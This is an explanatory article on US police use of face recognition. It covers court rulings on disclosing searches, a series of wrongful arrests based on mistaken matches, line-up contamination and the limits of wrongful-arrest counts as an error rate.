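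Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024) and The Washington Post both report that the New York police declined to hand over the records that a court in another state had ordered disclosed, and that prosecutors reduced the charges as a result. The defence never saw the records. By then Arteaga had spent four years in jail awaiting trial. He pleaded guilty to second-degree robbery, he said, to get back to his two children, and he still maintains that he is innocent.

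Three years later, the state's highest court narrowed the rule and strengthened it. Miles was charged with a murder in Jersey City in June 2021. An informant who had not seen the shooting identified a man in nearby footage by his nickname and gave the police an Instagram account. An officer then ran the account's profile picture through a face search. No witness has identified Miles as the gunman. The trial judge ordered the prosecution to hand over the same thirteen items, and in January 2025 the New Jersey Appellate Division (2025) upheld the order because it found that *Arteaga* applied.

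In *State v. Tybear Miles* (June 2026), Justice Fasciale wrote for a unanimous court that the thirteen items are not a checklist for every case. The prosecution must identify the software and show how the police used it. This covers the version, published error rates, the operator, the probe image and any edits to it, the photographs the search returned, and the scores with their scale. But a defendant has to show a particular need for source code and other trade secrets. Miles's lawyer had told the court he didn't know how helpful the source code would be.

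This is a sensible place to draw the line. An expert can usually learn more about one search from the error rates for the version in use, the candidate list and the edited probe image than from the code, just as a police force can test an algorithm without seeing its training data. The prosecution had argued that the search was only an investigative tool it would not rely on at trial. The court answered that the records could help Miles challenge the witnesses who identified him, criticise the investigation and point to somebody else.

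According to EPIC's *New Jersey Court Rules State Must Disclose Facial Recognition Use* (2026), the state must now disclose any use of the technology in criminal cases. The court's opinion is slightly more cautious. The court tied disclosure to the facts of each case, but added that this basic information will usually be "the minimum necessary to safeguard a defendant's right to a fair trial".

A right to the records does little for a defendant if nobody kept them. When the prosecution looked for the search behind Miles's arrest, the New Jersey State Police found no record of any request, and the public defender's office told the court that it was very unclear where the results had come from. The judge-first procedure would leave a record of what the reviewer saw and decided, and when. Defendants in New Jersey can now ask for this information.

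New Jersey's rulings don't bind other states, where the rules are patchy. Colorado has required the police to disclose face searches since 2022, and the police in Arvada gave The Washington Post documents showing they had done so every time. In 2024 a Minnesota judge excluded a face recognition result from a theft case because the software does not "consistently produce accurate results". The Post found no federal law on the technology and no agreement among courts on whether the *Brady* rule covers it.

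### What disclosure changes

Nobody appears to have compared what happens to defendants who learn of a search with what happens to those who don't. The Washington Post counted how often the police told people, and the rest of the evidence is individual cases. Quran Reid, arrested over purses bought with stolen cards in Louisiana, had been in jail for days when his lawyer told him that software had picked him. The detective's sworn statement had mentioned only "a credible source". The case collapsed when the lawyer pointed out that Reid has a mole on his face and the man in the footage does not. A reviewer with only the photographs could have checked this before the arrest.

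Such cases come to light because something went wrong, so they can't show how often disclosure helps an innocent person, or how often it helps a guilty one bargain for a lesser charge. Colorado is the obvious place to study this, since a researcher could compare dismissals and guilty pleas before and after the 2022 law. For the earlier years, the police would have to identify old cases from their search logs. Miami's logs were good enough for reporters to do this, but only about a dozen of the 186 people arrested there (1 in 16) were told of the search, which is too few for a comparison.

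## From a match to an arrest

To prevent arrests like Quran Reid's, police forces that use face recognition usually have a rule that a match is only a lead and that officers must find other evidence before they ask for a warrant. In Jacksonville Beach, Florida, a police order describes matches as "strictly investigative leads", according to the American Civil Liberties Union's (ACLU) *First Amended Complaint* (2026) in a lawsuit over one of that department's cases.

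The rule's weakness is that it rarely defines what counts as other evidence. The Jacksonville Beach order doesn't tell officers what they need before they show a witness a photograph or apply for a warrant. An officer can decide that two pictures show the same man and believe that this satisfies the rule. But the officer's judgment adds little, because people who already know the software's answer need less resemblance to say "same".

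### Arrests with nothing but a match

The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) has the best count of how often police break the rule. Its reporters identified 75 US police departments that use face recognition, and 40 of them shared records of arrests it had led to. Seventeen of the 40 gave too little detail to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. Fifteen of the other 23, in 12 states, had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies. Some officers relied on their own comparison of the photographs, and others showed the suspect's picture to a witness.

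The 15 out of 23 are departments, not arrests, so a department that did this once counts the same as one that did it every month. The departments that kept records and shared them may also differ from the rest. The figure also does not show that the people arrested were innocent. In Florence, Kentucky, police made arrests in four such cases. One person pleaded guilty to theft, and the other three cases were still pending when the Post published. The local prosecutor, Louis Kelly, said he trusted officers' judgement in identifying suspects. A federal judge has since been more critical of an arrest by the same department.

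### How a search taints a line-up

In more than half of the wrongful arrests the ACLU knows of, police looked for evidence beyond the match and found a witness who picked the same person from a photo line-up. A line-up shows the witness the suspect among several people whom the police know to be innocent, called fillers. This works as a test because an innocent suspect should look no more like the culprit than the fillers do. With five fillers, a guessing witness will pick an innocent suspect about one time in six.

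A face search makes a line-up less reliable because it picks out people who look like the culprit, even when the culprit isn't in the gallery. An officer puts one of these lookalikes in a line-up with fillers chosen to resemble him, so the fillers look less like the culprit than the lookalike does. The witness compares the six faces with a memory and picks the closest. The officer then tells a judge that the software and a witness identified the same man, though the witness has only repeated the software's mistake.

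A pick is worth something only if witnesses pick guilty suspects more often than innocent ones:

odds after the pick = odds before the pick × (a / b)

where the odds are those that the suspect is guilty, a is the chance that the witness picks a guilty suspect and b is the chance that the witness picks an innocent one. Suppose a is 60% and b is 10% in an ordinary line-up, so that a pick multiplies the odds by six. It would raise an "84% match" that has a 39% chance of being right, as in the earlier example, to 79%. If the suspect is a lookalike whom witnesses pick 50% of the time, the pick multiplies the odds by only 1.2, and the chance rises from 39% to 43%. The 60%, 10% and 50% are invented, but b should come close to a whenever the lookalike is a good one.

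Gary Wells, a psychologist at Iowa State University who studies mistaken witnesses, told the Post that police may effectively "trick" a witness in this way. Better software and bigger galleries make the problem worse, and a second witness may not help much, since the same lookalike can fool both. Choosing the fillers from the same candidate list would restore some of the lineup's value as a test, because every face would then resemble the culprit and at most one could be the right person. It would also make guilty suspects harder to pick out, so a force should test the method in experiments before adopting it.

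Line-ups also go wrong for reasons unrelated to software. Christopher Gatlin became a suspect when detectives near St Louis ran a face recognition search on a blurred image of a hooded, masked man who had beaten a security guard. The guard had a brain injury and remembered almost nothing. Body-camera footage shows him favouring another man in the line-up until a detective urged him to think about the attacker's complexion and hat. He then picked Gatlin. Police had no other evidence. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail before a judge watched the footage and excluded the identification. Prosecutors dropped the case in March 2024.

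### Three arrests and the checks police skipped

Police in Fargo, North Dakota, were looking for a woman who had used a false military ID to take money from bank accounts. A face search pointed to Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother who lives more than 1,000 miles away in Elizabethton, Tennessee. According to Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work*, the officer in charge seems to have relied on the match and a basic comparison with her driving licence and social media accounts. In her lawsuit, described in Wendela's *Tennessee Grandmother's $10M Lawsuit Exposes the Risks of AI Policing*, Lipps says that no bank witness had identified her.

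The police did not check whether she had been in North Dakota. US marshals arrested her at gunpoint in July 2025 while she was babysitting. Her lawyer later obtained bank records showing her depositing social security cheques and buying cigarettes and petrol near her home at the time of the frauds. Prosecutors dropped the charges, and she left jail on Christmas Eve after 163 days in custody. She says she had lost her home, car and dog by then.

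The police dispute how much of that time they were responsible for. Chief Travis Stefonowicz told Fox News (*Facial recognition jails innocent grandmother, attorney says*) that Tennessee had held her on a probation violation, and that his department couldn't tell whether that or her fight against extradition had kept her there. But by his own timeline, she spent about eight weeks in custody in North Dakota, and the detective didn't know she was there for the first five. Fargo police consider the case open, and prosecutors could bring the charges again.

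In Jacksonville, Florida, a man bought a car in April 2025 from someone he had met in a supermarket car park, then learned it was stolen. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* reports that the sheriff's office ran footage of the seller through face recognition, which returned Jalil Richardson as an "85 percent match". Richardson lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and his time cards showed he was at work during the sale. The only other step Reason could identify was that investigators showed a photo line-up to the witness and the witness's brother. A call to Richardson's employer might have cleared him. He spent 86 days in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges, and he says he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

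The sheriff's office replied that it was incorrect to assume face recognition had been the deciding factor. A year earlier its sheriff, T.K. Waters, had said that if someone offered him a match as grounds for an arrest, he would probably throw them out of his office. He was talking about the case of Robert Dillon, which also began with a search by the sheriff's office. The ACLU is suing on Dillon's behalf.

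Most of this account of Dillon's case is the ACLU's allegation, which no court has yet decided. In November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach tried to persuade a girl under 12 to leave with him. An officer photographed the security footage on a computer screen, apparently with his phone. The man's face in the pictures was blurry, turned and partly in shadow. A sergeant in the sheriff's office ran a search, apparently with those pictures, and reported that Dillon, a crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers, was "a 93% match on facial features". As far as the ACLU knows, the sergeant didn't mention how many other candidates the search had returned or how poor the image was.

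The investigator, Scott O'Connell, telephoned Dillon that day. Dillon said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. About four weeks later, another officer showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager, who said she was 100% sure that Dillon was the man. She had been working that night but was too busy to hear everything the man said to the girl. She had also described the man as a regular customer, but Dillon lives 300 miles away. Police never showed the photographs to the girl.

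Better evidence was available. The man had collected food apparently ordered online, so the restaurant probably had a name, a phone number or payment details, and footage of his earlier visits might have shown his face more clearly. According to the ACLU, O'Connell asked for neither. He did request number-plate records, which showed neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county over the three days around the incident. This was only weak evidence of Dillon's innocence, since he could have travelled another way, but O'Connell left it out of the warrant application, along with the phone call, the scar and the manager's remark about a regular customer. Police arrested Dillon in August 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charge more than two months later, after his lawyer gave them evidence that he had been at work, according to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man*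 (2026).

### Detroit before and after its settlement

Detroit police wrongly arrested people even though they had the lead-only rule. They began using face recognition in 2017 and wrote their first policy on it in 2019, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. The policy allowed searches only for suspected violent crimes or home invasions, and prohibited arrests based on a match alone. In January 2020 they arrested Robert Williams over a theft of watches. A trained state examiner had picked him from the candidate list, and a line-up then seemed to confirm her choice. She later testified that she "loved" the growth pattern of his facial hair and the thickness of his lips.

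Police arrested Porcha Woodruff in the same way in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, and held her in a cell for 11 hours. Detectives had run petrol station video from a carjacking through the software and put an old photograph of her in a line-up, and the victim picked her. Yu and Wessler of the ACLU list the pregnancy among the visible differences between wrongly arrested people and the suspects. Detectives could have asked the victim whether the woman in the carjacking was pregnant and compared the answer with Woodruff's appearance.

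Detroit treats a match as only a lead and requires a second examiner to corroborate it, but neither rule would reliably catch such a mistake. The line-up counted as the extra evidence needed beyond the lead, and a second examiner looks only at faces.

Under a June 2024 settlement with Williams, the city paid him $300,000 and agreed that officers must have independent evidence, beyond a face recognition lead and a line-up, before they request an arrest warrant. Indiana has since passed a similar law.

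Detroit's police ran 136 searches in 2021, 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and 9 in 2025. Only one of the nine produced a lead. The settlement probably contributed to the fall, though Woodruff's lawsuit came first and the number was already declining. The ACLU's list includes no wrongful arrest in Detroit since Woodruff's, but this is weak evidence that the new rule works. The 236 searches of 2021 and 2023 led to one known wrongful arrest. At that rate, the 37 searches of 2024 and 2025 would have led to about 0.16, so there would probably have been none even without the rule. The figures also don't show whether detectives solved fewer crimes.

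### What judges have decided

The settlement gives people in Detroit more protection than Woodruff got from a court. Michigan Public (2025) reports that in August 2025 Judge Judith Levy called Woodruff's arrest and jailing "troubling for many reasons" but dismissed her lawsuit against the officer who had prepared the warrant. Levy found that Woodruff's lawyer had not shown a lack of probable cause, the reasonable grounds that American police need for an arrest. The victim had picked Woodruff, and the officer was not immediately aware of anything that would have ruled her out as an accomplice. Woodruff's lawyer said he would appeal.

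On 6 November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky considered an arrest made without a line-up. A man had tried to cash an apparently fraudulent cheque at a bank in Florence in August 2024. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran the man's face through an AI search, which returned a booking photograph of Alain Vizcay Osorio and a Facebook profile under another name. Osorio lived in Nebraska and was at work there at the time. According to *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, an account of the ruling in the Argentine legal paper Diario Judicial, the two men had little in common besides being Black and having facial hair. In the sworn complaint behind the arrest warrant, Kilmer wrote that he had found the photograph with "investigative tools" and that the men matched. Osorio spent about two weeks in custody, and prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2025.

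Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit, holding that the Constitution forbids an arrest on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Kilmer argued that no earlier case had clearly established this, which would normally protect an officer from paying damages. Meredith thought any reasonable officer would know it anyway, and compared trusting the software without question to trusting a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that answers questions at random.

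The ruling is strongly worded, but it came at an early stage of one case. Meredith had to assume that Osorio's version of events was true, and Kilmer, who denies wrongdoing, may still win immunity if the evidence turns out differently. Other courts don't have to follow the ruling. It also doesn't resolve Woodruff's problem, because her arrest rested on both a match and a witness.

In Ohio, Judge Richard McMonagle threw out evidence from a murder suspect's home because police had obtained the search warrant with a face match that he compared to an anonymous tip, according to Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case*. An appeal court told him to reconsider because he had not properly stated his reasons, Bloomberg Law's *Scrutinize Facial Recognition Tech in Warrant, Ohio Court Orders* reports.

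### Taking the match away

Both cases depend on what evidence remains if the match is removed. American courts apply a similar test when an officer has misled a judge, striking out the false statements and asking whether the rest still shows probable cause. Defence lawyers in the Ohio case argued that the remaining evidence would be insufficient (Kessler, Thaxter and colleagues, *State v. Tolbert*). In Osorio's case, Meredith found that the rest of the document described the crime but not who had committed it.

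An officer or a supervisor can apply the test before anyone goes to a judge, and it would have stopped the arrests of Lipps and Osorio. But in its simple form it would have allowed the arrests of Richardson, Dillon and Woodruff, because a line-up remains as evidence when the match is set aside.

A stricter form, which removes everything police learned because of the match, goes too far. Phone records and bank statements can still be excellent evidence, even when police looked them up because a search had named that person. The test is whether the evidence would look different if the software had picked an innocent lookalike. Phone records would probably put the lookalike somewhere else, and fingerprints, DNA and the name on a food order would also differ. But a witness would probably still pick him, and a detective would probably still think the faces match. Police should therefore ignore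 a pick from a line-up prompted by a match when they count the evidence for an arrest, though a witness who rejects the suspect has given them a good reason to stop.

This version would have prevented all five arrests. It would also have caught a different mistake in Miami, where the software correctly identified Jason Vernau in a bank's video, but the bank had sent police the wrong clip. Vernau had cashed a legitimate cheque on the day of the fraud. Police had no evidence against him except the video, and they never checked his accounts or the time of the transaction.

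The test covers only evidence against the suspect, but police sometimes also hold evidence in the suspect's favour. New Jersey police arrested Nijeer Parks although fingerprints and DNA from the scene pointed to someone else. A warrant application should therefore include any evidence that points away from the suspect. The test will also delay some correct arrests, such as that of the man in Florence who pleaded guilty. Police could keep investigating the lead, but where a blurred video is the only evidence, some guilty people will go free.

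### Training

Training could make officers more willing to look for such evidence, but many have had little. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported in 2023 that six agencies had run about 60,000 face searches without requiring training for the staff who ran them. Ten of the 196 FBI staff who had used one face recognition service had completed its training.

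Police in Reno, Nevada, had no policy on face recognition. In September 2023 a casino's face recognition system wrongly matched Jason Killinger to a man the casino had banned for sleeping on the premises. Killinger was carrying a valid driving licence with his photograph and a different name on it, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. The officer, a rookie, rang his sergeant, who told him to arrest Killinger and check his fingerprints. The officer suspected Killinger of conspiring with someone at the licensing agency. He later testified that the arrest should never have happened and that a match needed corroboration.

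The casino's security director estimated that about 10% of the system's alerts were false, while a former guard put the share closer to half, according to Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*. Neither figure comes from a proper count, but either should have led an officer to trust a driving licence over an alert.

Training does not always prevent mistakes, though. The state examiner who picked Robert Williams was trained, and Sheriff Waters knew that a match was not enough. Detroit's settlement forbids any officer to request a warrant based only on a face recognition lead and a line-up, whether or not the officer remembers the training.

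### What police gain

Police who use the software value it mostly for its speed. Robert Swanson, the police chief in Middleburg Heights, a suburb of Cleveland, said that identifying a suspect used to take weeks or months, if it happened at all, and now can take minutes. News 5 Cleveland's *Northeast Ohio police lean more on facial recognition technology* reports that his force ran 1,377 searches in 2025, mostly over thefts, for a population of 15,000. In one case the software matched a suspected shoplifter, whom police arrested two weeks later after he allegedly returned to the shop in the same clothes. An innocent lookalike would probably have been wearing different clothes.

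Face recognition does help police solve crimes, but it is hard to measure how much because police count searches rather than solved crimes, and Swanson said that one case may need several searches. In the best-known success, identifying people who attacked the US Capitol in January 2021, investigators also used phone location data and social media posts. That investigation led to more than 1,200 convictions.

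Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* argues that the mistake is usually made by the police and not the software, which is if anything too good at finding similar faces. That fairly describes most of these cases, and every arrest here required a person to skip a check. But a force that buys the software will get convincing lookalikes, and it has to plan for what its officers do with them. Getting a name quickly leaves time for checks. O'Connell had a name six weeks after the incident at the McDonald's, and by the ACLU's account nobody touched the file for the next six months.

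### Why the number of wrongful arrests gives no error rate

By July 2026 the ACLU knew of 15 people in the United States whom police had wrongly arrested after relying on an incorrect match. Clearview alone had handled 2 million police searches by June 2024, more than 130,000 for every known wrongful arrest. That ratio doesn't show how often arrests based on a match are wrongful, because most searches probably lead to no arrest, and nobody knows how many do. Most American police departments don't have to report that they use face recognition, and few keep records of its use.

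The count of 15 is also a minimum. A case is counted only if the suspect learns of the face recognition search, which defendants seldom do, and can then prove he or she was elsewhere. Lipps had bank records and Richardson had time cards. Gatlin thought he had been at home with his family, but police came to him eight months after the attack and he had no proof. An innocent person in his position might well accept a plea bargain, and the arrest would then not be counted as wrongful.

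Which cases to count is partly a matter of judgement. The ACLU's published list omits Osorio, and also Vernau, whom the Post included. It includes Javier Lorenzano-Nunez, whom Phoenix police arrested for a 1998 murder after searches that returned 250 possible matches. Defence lawyers said DNA, fingerprints and handwriting excluded him, and prosecutors dropped the charge, but the police stand by their case, according to ABC15's *About Face*.

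The list also cannot show a trend, because cases take so long to become public. Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother from Oklahoma, spent six months in jail after her arrest in June 2021 over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. Her case became public in April 2026. More arrests from 2024 and 2025 will probably come to light, and the recent rise could reflect more mistakes, more searches or more reporters asking about such cases.

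Most of the people on the list are Black, which fits NIST's finding that many algorithms have higher false positive rates for Black faces. But the list can't be used to measure those rates. Police may search for Black suspects more often, as in Detroit, where all nine requests in 2025 concerned Black men, and Black people may be overrepresented in galleries of arrest photographs. Either would produce more wrongful arrests of Black people even if the software had the same false positive rate for every group.

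A police force could calculate a proper rate of mistaken arrests by listing every arrest that followed a search, drawing a random sample, and having somebody outside the force look for evidence, such as phone or work records, that would distinguish the culprit from a lookalike. The force would need a log that connects searches to arrests and shows who reviewed what. New York's police ran about 26,000 face recognition analyses in 2025, which should be enough for a sample, but Biometric Update's *NYPD facial recognition oversight gaps exposed after 26,000 searches* reports that authorised units had failed to document peer reviews. The Intelligence Division's logs marked about a third of searches from 2024 and 2025 as having had no supervisory review.
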